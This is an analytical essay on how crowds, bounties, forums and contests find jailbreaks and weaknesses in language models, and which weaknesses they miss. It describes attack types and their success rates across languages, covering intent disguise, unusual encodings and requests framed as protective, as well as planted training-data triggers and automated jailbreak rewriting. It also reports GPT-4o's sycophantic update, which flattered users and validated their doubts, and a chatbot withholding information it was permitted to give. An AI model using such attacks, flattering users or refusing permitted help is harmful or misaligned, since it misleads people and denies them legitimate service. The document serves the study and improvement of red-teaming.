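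Developers can't pay for every finding, and if they rewarded every narrow jailbreak, people would submit endless variants. Universal jailbreaks are rarer and more dangerous, so it makes sense to pay the most for them. But it would be a mistake to treat the resulting reports as a survey of what is wrong with the model.

### Why finders don't report

Someone who finds a vulnerability that nobody will pay for may still want to report it. Their decision depends partly on what happens to people who test models without permission.

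A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to ban or sue people who test its systems in good faith. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules of its main bounty, but it doesn't mention account bans, which most amateurs have more reason to fear. Two hundred attempts to get past a safeguard look much the same in the company's monitoring whether the person wants to report the result or use it.

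An amateur would also have trouble qualifying. Participants have to agree that they are testing only to find and report possible flaws. They must create their test accounts with a HackerOne email address, and they can't tell a third party that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission. Somebody who plays with a model for fun on an ordinary account, finds something odd and shows it to friends on Discord has broken at least one of these rules. Since jailbreaks are out of scope, it isn't clear that the promise would cover even a jailbreaker who obeyed all of them.

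Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that good-faith researchers need a legal safe harbour to protect them from lawsuits and a technical one to protect them from losing their accounts. They observe that companies' terms of service and enforcement make some researchers afraid to test models or publish what they find. Special access programmes for researchers don't solve this, because the company still chooses who gets in and may prefer people who agree with it.

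One objection to protecting researchers is that anyone caught misusing a model would claim to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent organisations, such as universities, help decide who gets protected access, and giving suspended researchers a proper way to appeal. This would work well for an academic with a research plan, but much less well for a pseudonymous teenager who had no plan until the jailbreak worked. Amateurs would benefit more from an appeal based on what they did with the jailbreak than from approval in advance.

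Someone who finds a flaw and isn't afraid to report it may still not know whom to tell. A later paper by Longpre and colleagues (2025), *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many more kinds of flaw than security bounties do, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. A shared system matters because the same attack often works on several developers' models. At present, a hobbyist who wants to tell all of them has to find and follow a different set of rules for each, while posting the prompt on X takes a minute and reaches them all.

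The standard form would also make reports more useful, because it would have fields for the model's version and how to reproduce the result, which a screenshot usually leaves out. But long forms put people off, and hobbyists who struggle to keep organized notes are unlikely to enjoy filling one in. A developer could ask for the conversation first and collect the rest itself.

Other people want their jailbreaks to stay secret. Some of the Discord users whom Shen and colleagues observed in 2023 asked each other to keep a group of prompts off public sites, presumably so that the prompts would go on working. The Russian-speaking hacker who built an attack tool on jailbroken Claude models had a business to protect. A safe harbour wouldn't persuade the Discord users or the hacker to report. A reward might persuade the hacker, but it would have to exceed what the tool would earn before the jailbreak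 stopped working.

Confidentiality terms deter a different group. Pliny the Liberator and the BT6 group turn down work if they can't publish the data, so they would reject OpenAI's biology bounties whatever the reward. They are likely to publish similar findings outside the programme or work on another model instead, and the developer loses the chance to see their findings first.

### Reddit's ban on a jailbreaking forum

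Developers learn about many unreported jailbreaks by reading public forums. In December 2025, Reddit banned one of the largest of these forums, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 users. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that a notice on the forum's page cited a breach of Reddit's Rule 8, and that users had received no warning.

Rule 8 prohibits interfering with the normal use of Reddit and has no mention of AI. The notice included no explanation of what the forum had done. Some users guessed that the forum's prompts might affect Reddit's deals to supply data to AI companies.

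At about the same time, Pliny noticed that X was changing its terms of service from 15 January 2026 to forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls. People who broke this rule could lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb saw a coordinated effort by big platforms to end jailbreaking, but two companies acting in the same month is weak evidence of coordination. X also has its own chatbot, Grok, to protect. A ban on attacking Grok wouldn't necessarily apply to posting a jailbreak of ChatGPT, but a cautious person might still decide not to post one.

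After the ban, jailbreakers moved to existing Discord servers, and some took their prompts to decentralised platforms. Discord was already a major source, and *PrompTrend* had found more new jailbreaks there than anywhere else. Developers therefore probably lost few of the newest ideas, but they lost a place where anyone could search old posts, see which prompts people still used and read complaints about those that had stopped working. On Discord, a researcher has to find and join the right server, and can lose access if someone removes the channel.

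The ban also makes the public record harder to interpret, much as the move to websites such as FlowGPT did in 2023. Casual members of a large forum are less likely than enthusiasts to follow it to a private server, so later collections may contain more work by people who jailbreak regularly.

### The method Pliny kept back

In July 2026 Pliny announced a universal jailbreaking method but said it would stay private, for fear of "more model bans". This was a change for Pliny, who had previously turned down a $30,000 bounty and insisted on open data.

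The ban Pliny had just experienced was the US government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received it on 12 June, and it covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to the company, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the jailbroken model found a few minor, known software flaws. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June, and Fable returned for everyone a few days later.

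Because of one jailbreak, which Anthropic says gave attackers almost nothing new, all the model's users lost access for more than two weeks, and the model was more restricted when it returned. Someone who wants everyone to have unrestricted access to AI could reasonably regard this as a disaster. Pliny's ideology is usually a reason to publish jailbreaks, but it becomes a reason not to if publishing leads governments to withdraw models.

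But publication by amateurs doesn't seem to have caused the June order, which followed the Amazon researchers' report. Pliny's public claim about Fable came out the same week, but Anthropic doesn't mention it as a cause. Reporting a jailbreak privately may not prevent a ban either, because Anthropic has promised to notify the government when it learns of significant ones. Anyone who thinks a severe jailbreak will lead to a ban therefore has a reason to tell nobody, including the developer.

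Pliny's announcement is poor evidence that the method works, because it gives no one else a chance to test the method. It still brings Pliny some of the credit for a universal jailbreak. Pliny has broken many models before, so the claim is plausible, but the dispute over Fable shows how much such a claim can depend on which model answered and what the answer contained. Pliny could support the claim without publishing the method by letting a trusted outsider choose the questions and watch the model answer them.

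If the method does work, the developer can't fix the vulnerability, and other people may find it independently. This is awkward for governments, because export controls may keep a vulnerable model away from attackers for a while but also encourage the people who like these models most to keep their best finds to themselves. One announcement can't show how many others have made the same decision, because people can withhold a find without saying so.

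### The dispute over publishing jailbreaks

Supporters of publishing jailbreaks argue, much as hackers on Bugtraq did in the 1990s, that publication forces companies to act and warns the people at risk. Publication also lets outsiders check both the jailbreaker's claim and the developer's reply.

The warning is less useful for models than it was for software. An administrator who read about a flaw on Bugtraq could switch off the affected program or change its settings, but a person who reads about a jailbreak of a commercial model usually can't do anything to the model. The warning helps businesses that build on a model more than ordinary users. The bookshop, for example, could take its chatbot offline, or at least remove the wholesale prices.

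Opponents point out that imitators need hardly any skill. An expert can take days to turn a description of a software flaw into an attack, but anyone can paste a prompt. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this by giving a public method the full score for discoverability and giving zero to one that a trusted person keeps confidential.

Because the scale counts discoverability, publishing a jailbreak raises its severity score. Anthropic plans to use severity to decide how quickly to respond, so someone whose private report gets no answer can make the same jailbreak more urgent by publishing it. The higher score correctly reflects the added danger, but it also rewards people for not waiting. If Anthropic also used the total score to set rewards, it would pay less to people who didn't publish. It could avoid this by leaving discoverability out of the payment calculation.

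The harm from publishing a jailbreak depends on how many people already know the method and how much faster the developer fixes it once it is public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people are misusing a jailbreak in secret. Publishing it would attract 1,000 misusers, but the developer would block it within three days, which makes 3,000 person-days of misuse. If a private report leads to a fix in 90 days, the ten secret users add up to 900 person-days, so reporting privately is better. If the developer would take more than 300 days to act on a private report, or would never fix the jailbreak, publishing is better.

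This calculation holds only if all misuse is equally harmful and the fix works. A thousand people who get a chatbot to swear do less harm than one who gets real help with a weapon. Publishing a minor jailbreak therefore does little damage even if many people copy it, but a single person copying a severe one could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of everything the public learns. If the fix blocks only the original wording, the case against publishing the full prompt is stronger, because imitators can use it as a starting point for new versions.

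The standard compromise in software security is for the finder to tell the company about a flaw first and publish it after a set time. This protects users for a while but stops the company from delaying forever. Anthropic does this when it finds flaws in other people's software. According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it cut the wait in November 2026 from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, because AI was changing how people find vulnerabilities.

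People who find flaws in Anthropic's own systems don't get the same terms. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish, but it asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it. It refers them to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines and lets them report similar flaws to other companies. A fixed deadline would still be fairer, and it might attract some people who avoid bounties because they want to publish.

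Jailbreaks would need a somewhat different disclosure deadline from software flaws, since a developer often can't tell when one is fully fixed. Finders could describe the type of attack, the models affected and the success rate after 45 days, but hold back the exact prompt for as long as rewordings of it still work. That would give researchers and businesses most of what they need. People who jailbreak for an audience, or who believe models shouldn't have restrictions at all, might still prefer to post a screenshot on the first day.

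## Finding and covering what the crowd misses

Even a developer that reads forums, pays bounties and sponsors contests will get no reports of some kinds of weakness. The model may not have them, hardly anyone may have looked for them, or whoever found them may have kept quiet. To judge which is more likely, the developer needs at least a rough idea of how many people tried to find them.

### What a lack of reports proves

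Suppose customers make 5,000 attempts to get the bookshop's chatbot to reveal an ending and 50 attempts to get the wholesale prices, and each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.002. As before, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Somebody is almost certain to get an ending (over 99.9%), but there is only a 9.5% chance that anybody gets the prices, even though both are equally easy to extract.

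The shop also has to hear about a success. If people report one success in ten, each attempt has a 0.0002 chance of leading to a report, so the chance of at least one report is about 63% for the endings and 1% for the prices.

The same formula gives an upper limit on an attack's success rate when every attempt has failed. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is 0.06% after 5,000 failures but about 6% after 50, and an attack that works 6% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 tries.

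That bound assumes that somebody counted the failures. The shop usually knows only that no report has arrived, and if people report one in ten of their successes, the bound is about ten times as high. Fifty attempts with no reports could then come from an attack that works 58% of the time. The bound also applies only to goals that people tried. If nobody has asked the chatbot for other customers' addresses, the shop can't tell from 5,000 failed attempts to get an ending whether the chatbot would give those addresses out.

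Copying makes the effective number of attempts smaller still. Suppose the 5,000 attempts use only 100 different ideas, with 50 people trying each, and an idea either always works or never does. Repeating a failed idea then adds nothing, so the effective number of attempts is 100. If one idea in 500 works, the chance that the crowd has found one is 18%, compared with 99.9% if all 5,000 attempts had used different ideas. Real models answer partly at random, so repetition helps a little, but much less than the same number of independent attempts would.

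A developer can estimate n, the number of attempts, by asking the people who made them. In a pilot programme on AI applications, the US standards agency NIST (2025) used a questionnaire to ask red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. People's memories of this are unreliable, but most forum posts don't include even a rough count of failures.

### Harmful answers that nobody shows off

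Jailbreakers probably seldom look for flaws that win them no admiration, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter users. A person who wrongly believes that the neighbours are spying on them doesn't need a jailbreak to get a flattering chatbot to agree, and may be pleased with the answer.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update with this fault to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company saw risks in this, including to mental health.

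Before the launch, OpenAI's standard behaviour tests of the update gave good results. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and launched it.

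User approval had probably also helped cause the problem. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Asking users whether they liked the updated model was therefore a poor way to detect the sycophancy.

The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

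This was a failure of OpenAI's own testing, so it doesn't show directly what amateurs overlook. Better evidence comes from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), which sorted nearly 15,000 conversations into 20 groups by subject. Some came from red-teaming exercises, including the 2023 contest at DEF CON and an earlier exercise at Anthropic. Others came from ordinary users who had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. Advice and recommendations were the subject of 30% of the conversations that users flagged, but only 0.4% of those from DEF CON and 0.5% of those from Anthropic's exercise. Passwords and personal or financial data featured in 25% of the DEF CON conversations and 3% of those that users flagged.

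Users may flag an answer just because it recommended a bad restaurant, so most of that 30% probably wasn't dangerous. But the red teamers spent almost no time on the kind of conversation users complained about most.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. If volunteers only rate the answers, they could repeat the original mistake, since flattered users may give high ratings. A more reliable test would present the model with a mistaken belief and check whether it agrees.

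### Languages with few jailbreakers

The jailbreaking communities that researchers have studied mostly write in English, and finding a weakness that appears only in Khmer or Lao takes someone who speaks the language. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has run two exercises to find such weaknesses. The second, in January 2026, brought more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries to Singapore to try to extract secrets from seven simulated applications, which were built in English and then translated. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

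| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disguising the intent through phrasing or a change of language | 48% | 59% |
| Changing the spelling, encoding or format | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or local customs | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a legitimate task | 46% | 47% |

The applications were more vulnerable in regional languages to two types of attack, most clearly to unusual spellings and encodings, although IMDA concludes that this was true of most types. The fourth row is practically a tie. Attacks that relied on social conventions worked better in English, which is surprising because local knowledge should help most with those attacks.

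The most striking example in the report is a participant who extracted a secret in Khmer at the first attempt but needed 58 attempts in English. An early summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), adds that the English version took more than an hour. The averages in the table are better evidence, because a single result like this could be luck. If the true success rate were one in 58 in both languages, one person would have a 1.7% chance of succeeding at the first attempt, but with 80 people in the same position, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of them would.

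Vietnamese participants found a weakness that let them finish their easy challenges within 30 minutes. When they tried the same strategy in other regional languages, such as Malay, it didn't work nearly as well. A developer that tests its model in Vietnamese therefore can't assume it has covered Malay, and may need separate testers for each language it supports.

Both underlying models were fairly small and open, so the gap may differ for the strongest models. The exercise shows that weaknesses exist in these languages, but it didn't measure how many amateurs use them for jailbreaking. Only the make-up of the known communities suggests that crowds neglect these weaknesses.

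### Answers that an amateur can't check

Few amateurs can tell whether a chatbot's instructions for growing a dangerous virus would work. They may report impressive nonsense and overlook a dull-looking answer that contains the one detail an expert would worry about, so the developer doesn't learn about it.

Suppose the 5,000 attempts from the first example were about biology and succeeded at the same rate. If amateurs recognised one dangerous answer in four and reported one in ten of those, the chance of at least one report would fall from 63% to 22%.

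Organisers often avoid this problem by choosing a harmless secret. NIST asked red teamers to make a television-guide chatbot reveal spoilers, as a stand-in for private or dangerous information. Anyone who has watched the programme can check whether a spoiler is real. This is a sensible way to test whether a chatbot keeps a secret, but it can't show whether the testers would recognise a dangerous answer about biology.

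A better remedy is to have one group attack the model and another judge the results. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals judge the conversations about medicine and fact-checkers judge those about public affairs, while the attackers needed neither qualification. A developer could do the same with a crowd's jailbreak attempts about biology, provided it collects every conversation rather than only those the amateurs choose to submit.

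### Long tasks for agents

To attack an agent that handles email, a person needs an account, some realistic messages and a way to see what the agent did. If preparing and running each attempt takes an hour, compared with two minutes for a chatbot, 167 attempts on the agent take as long as 5,000 on the chatbot. With that much time, the chance of finding a weakness that appears once in 500 attempts falls from over 99.9% on the chatbot to 28% on the agent.

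The organiser can do the preparation instead. The applications in Singapore's 2026 challenge included an assistant that could sell items from a vending machine, one that wrote and ran code, and one that processed invoices. The participants included linguists and sociologists, and IMDA gave everyone some training first. All of them solved at least one of the seven challenges in English and one in their regional language. Only six people solved all seven in both languages, but participants had just three hours.

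Crowds will evidently attack agents if someone else builds the test. Nearly 2,000 people did so in Gray Swan's contest in spring 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, later partnered with Gray Swan and describes the partnership in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Gray Swan's chief executive thinks fewer people are now able to do this work, however. Getting crowds to test agents on long tasks is harder. An event that lasts an afternoon can't show what an agent does in the second week of a project, after it has collected hundreds of notes and files, and few amateurs will wait that long to learn whether an attack worked.

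### Weaknesses that need access to weights or training data

Some weaknesses are practically impossible to find by talking to a model. Suppose someone plants examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a certain sequence of ten random letters. There are about 141 trillion such sequences, so a billion guesses would have roughly a one in 140,000 chance of including the right one. A person with access to the training data could search for the planted examples directly.

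Feffer and colleagues found that crowds reached models only through an ordinary interface, while experts sometimes got versions with the safeguards removed. A developer needs such a version to learn how dangerous the model would be if a jailbreak bypassed every safeguard.

This gap mostly concerns closed models, because amateurs can examine the weights of an open model such as OLMo. NIST, IMDA, and Weidinger and colleagues all had people test models by chatting with them, so we can't tell from their results how much more they would have found with greater access.

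### Which gaps are shown and which are inferred

A gap in the crowd's coverage requires both a weakness and a lack of people looking for it. The evidence for each varies.

| Kind of weakness | Does it exist? | Do crowds neglect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery and bad advice | Yes. OpenAI had to withdraw an update. | Shown for advice, which made up less than 1% of conversations in two large exercises. Inferred for flattery. |
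| Regional languages | Yes, at least in two small models. | Inferred from the languages that known communities use. |
| Specialist answers, as in biology | Probably. Strong jailbroken models keep most of their scientific ability. | Inferred. Amateurs can't check the answers. |
| Long agent tasks | Shown for short tasks only. | Inferred from the cost of each attempt. |
| Hidden in weights or training data | Possible in principle. | Follows from the lack of access to closed models. |

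Amateurs' motives are a reason to suspect that the first four gaps exist, but advice is the only area where researchers have compared what red teamers did with what ordinary users complained about. A developer could fairly easily make the same comparison for languages, since it knows which languages its users write in and which ones appear in jailbreak reports.

### Assigning the targets

The simplest remedy is to tell people what to attack. Suppose the bookshop could persuade its customers to switch 1,500 of their 5,000 attempts from endings to wholesale prices. The chance of finding the weakness in the prices would rise from 9.5% to 95.5%, while the chance of finding the one in the endings would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

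Weidinger and colleagues tried this with 225 paid red teamers, who held 8,360 conversations with a model in January 2024. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining up to five elements. It selected a rule for the person to break, how aggressively to attack, and a purpose to imitate, such as searching for information. It also asked the person to pick a topic before starting. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program added a target group defined by race, gender or both. The program made its selections at random, so the attacks covered most of the groups evenly. The organisers paid for time rather than successful attacks, which removed the usual reason to rush for easy ones.

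Participants mostly followed their instructions. Conversations about gender or racial bias made up 42% of the sample from this exercise, compared with 3% at DEF CON and 6% in Anthropic's exercise. The even coverage also helped show that the model wasn't significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but was more likely to do so about some combinations, including some groups of non-white women. This pattern would have been very hard to find in a collection of screenshots.

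But organisers can assign only the targets they think of. Advice and recommendations made up 1.3% of the conversations in this exercise because nobody had listed them as a target. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that experts may find detailed instructions restrictive, and suggest giving those experts the instructions as a starting point.

### Recruiting people with different backgrounds

An organiser can recruit a more varied crowd instead of assigning targets, and hope that its members think of different ones. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise, held in autumn 2024 as part of NIST's pilot, that was open to any adult living in the United States. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists, policymakers and others as well as programmers, and 457 people enrolled. Their tasks were to get harmful food advice from a meal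 planner, errors from a travel planner and spoilers from a television guide.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that people from across a country bring a wider range of values and experience than a developer's own staff. This is plausible, but they give no figures on whether people with different backgrounds found different weaknesses. Also, all participants had the same three tasks, which left less room for such differences to appear.

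The organisers chose a team from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, at a security conference. Selecting by score may have reduced the variety, since it favours people who are good at the original tasks, although Kennedy and colleagues say the team still had a broad range of backgrounds. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that participants found 139 new ways to get past safeguards, but that the results stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the team's variety helped it find them.

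Weidinger and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether background matters, arranging for about half the attacks on a given group to come from its own members. These attackers were not significantly more successful than outsiders. But when judging conversations about hate speech, group members rated 50% as breaking the rules, compared with 41% for outsiders. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to stereotypes that sounded positive. For stereotypes overall, the difference between the judges was too small to rule out chance.

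An organiser with a limited recruitment budget should therefore probably spend more of it on judges than on attackers, at least for harms of this kind. Testing in other languages is an exception, because an attacker who can't write Khmer can't test a model in it.

### Rewarding evidence of bias

A bias bounty rewards people for showing that a system treats groups unfairly. Singapore's first red teaming challenge, in late 2024, worked much like one, although it awarded points for each find. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), experts from nine countries first discussed which biases mattered most in their own countries. Their lists included caste in India, physical appearance in South Korea and age in Vietnam. An organiser working only from an American list could easily have missed these.

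The organisers told participants to write as ordinary users would and to avoid hostile prompts. The scoring rules gave bonuses to those who found at least four of the five kinds of bias, and to teams for every ten unique finds. In half a day, 54 experts submitted 2,209 answers, and the judges accepted 60% as biased. In an online follow-up, 308 people submitted 3,104 answers over 12 days, and the judges accepted 61%. The conditions differed, but there is no sign that opening the challenge to more people lowered the quality of submissions.

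In the original challenge, judges accepted 67% of the answers submitted in regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. But a judge from each country assessed the regional-language answers, while people working with IMDA assessed the English ones. The national judges may have recognised more bias or applied a lower standard. The percentages also leave out every attempt that participants didn't submit.

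The scoring may have created a gap of its own. A find was worth three points if it took one prompt but only one point if it took three, because IMDA wanted short examples for future automated tests. 86% of the successes took a single prompt. This shows that bias can be easy to produce, but participants had good reason not to look for the kind that develops over a long conversation.

Judging was the hardest part of the project. Some prompts forced the model to say which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, and IMDA suspects that the model sometimes picked the one mentioned first. Asking again with the order reversed would help settle this. Several judges also disliked having to call every answer either harmful or harmless. A developer that offers cash for bias reports should expect many disputes like these, and could reduce them by requiring each report to include the results with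 the order reversed.

### Learning from ordinary users

People who use a model for its intended purpose run into problems that attackers don't look for. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot that compared the two groups directly. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested with fixed questions, with red teamers, and with people who used them for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a trip. NIST published example scores for three of the applications, from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk.

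| Application | Fixed questions | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A different method gave the highest score for each application. Red teaming alone would have made the meal planner look only slightly risky, although the planner did badly on simple questions, such as how to cook for a guest with coeliac disease.

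The television guide scored higher in ordinary use than in red teaming because ordinary users weren't satisfied. They gave it middling marks for helpfulness and completeness, but said it hadn't revealed any spoilers. The assessors who read the conversations found more broken rules in those with red teamers. NIST also counted it as a failure if the guide withheld information it was allowed to give, a fault that jailbreak bounties don't reward people for finding.

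NIST published these scores mainly to illustrate its method. Each row covers a single application, so we can't tell from the scores which method is best in general. But they suggest that a developer shouldn't substitute one method for the others.

The GPT-4o case is stronger evidence for the value of ordinary users, whose feedback helped to reveal within days a problem that the developer had missed during weeks of preparation. But these users were also the people at risk. Public reports can shorten the time that a harmful model stays in use, but they come only after the developer has released it.

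### Giving experts time and authority

Feffer and colleagues found that specialists and academics chose different risks than crowds did and explored them in more detail, partly because they had more resources. Experts can also work on products that a developer would hesitate to open to everyone. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had government institutes in the US and the UK test its models and later its agents, and that the work with NIST led to insights about two new vulnerabilities.

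Experts are expensive, however, and a small group can share a blind spot. When OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, some testers were so concerned about the change in tone and style that they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. Others sensed something was wrong, but the company released the update anyway. OpenAI has since said it will give such judgements more weight, even when the measurements look good, and without that change, hiring more experts would have made little difference.

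### Automating the search

A program can make thousands of attempts on a goal that bores people. To raise attempts from 50 to 5,000 in each of 14 languages, a developer would need about 70,000 conversations, which is a small job for an automated attacker.

Automated attacks already worked well on 2023 models. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 766 failed jailbreaks and had one AI model keep rewriting them while another rated how harmful the answers were. The rewritten versions succeeded in 729 cases, or 95%. By 2026, companies were using automated attackers such as Gray Swan's Shade to test new models, and an automated search could get past Anthropic's classifiers more than 90% of the time.

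Many automated attempts can still cover very little. Two attack tools studied in 2026 kept repeating a few tricks, much as people copy one another's jailbreaks, so their effective sample size was far smaller than the number of attempts. Rewarding a tool for using new techniques helped. A developer could also run several tools built on different models, though those models may have been trained on the same public jailbreaks.

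Automated testing also depends on choosing goals and recognising success. A program that isn't set up to look for sycophancy won't flag a flattering answer. A model that misses a veiled insult in Khmer when writing an answer may miss it again when judging one. IMDA's plan seems a reasonable way to combine people and programs. IMDA used people to discover which questions reveal bias in each country, and intends to turn those questions into tests that a program can repeat on every new model.

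### What beginners contribute

The crowd is worth keeping despite these gaps, because inexperienced people also find things that experts and programs miss. Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five out of ten or lower. They could all make as many or as few attempts as they liked. Some could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference.

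According to the paper's summary, people often succeeded regardless of expertise, but the experienced group had more successes and got more detailed answers, and some beginners failed completely.

The beginners' attempts were more varied, though. Forty-one of the experienced participants imitated known jailbreaks, often using the same keywords. The beginners had fewer examples in mind, and some presented the harmful request as a way to protect someone, a type of attack that wasn't in the researchers' collection of 448 jailbreaks. Everyone who tried this approach got at least one detailed answer. A hundred beginners who think for themselves may therefore add more to the estimate's effective n than a thousand people who paste in the same prompt.

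Beginners were also more likely to start by simply asking for the fake story. Of the 46 beginners, 39 did this, compared with 11 of the 46 experienced participants. GPT-3.5 refused every time. But if the developer had forgotten to protect against a particular harm, a direct request would be the quickest way to find out, and most of the experienced group would never have made one.

All 92 people had the same goal, so the study can't show whether beginners would choose more varied targets on their own. Yu and colleagues explained what a jailbreak was but deliberately showed no examples. An organiser could do the same with beginners and assign them a neglected goal, such as getting a chatbot to agree with a delusion. Examples might produce more successes, as the 2026 study of red-teaming instructions suggests, but more people would probably copy them.
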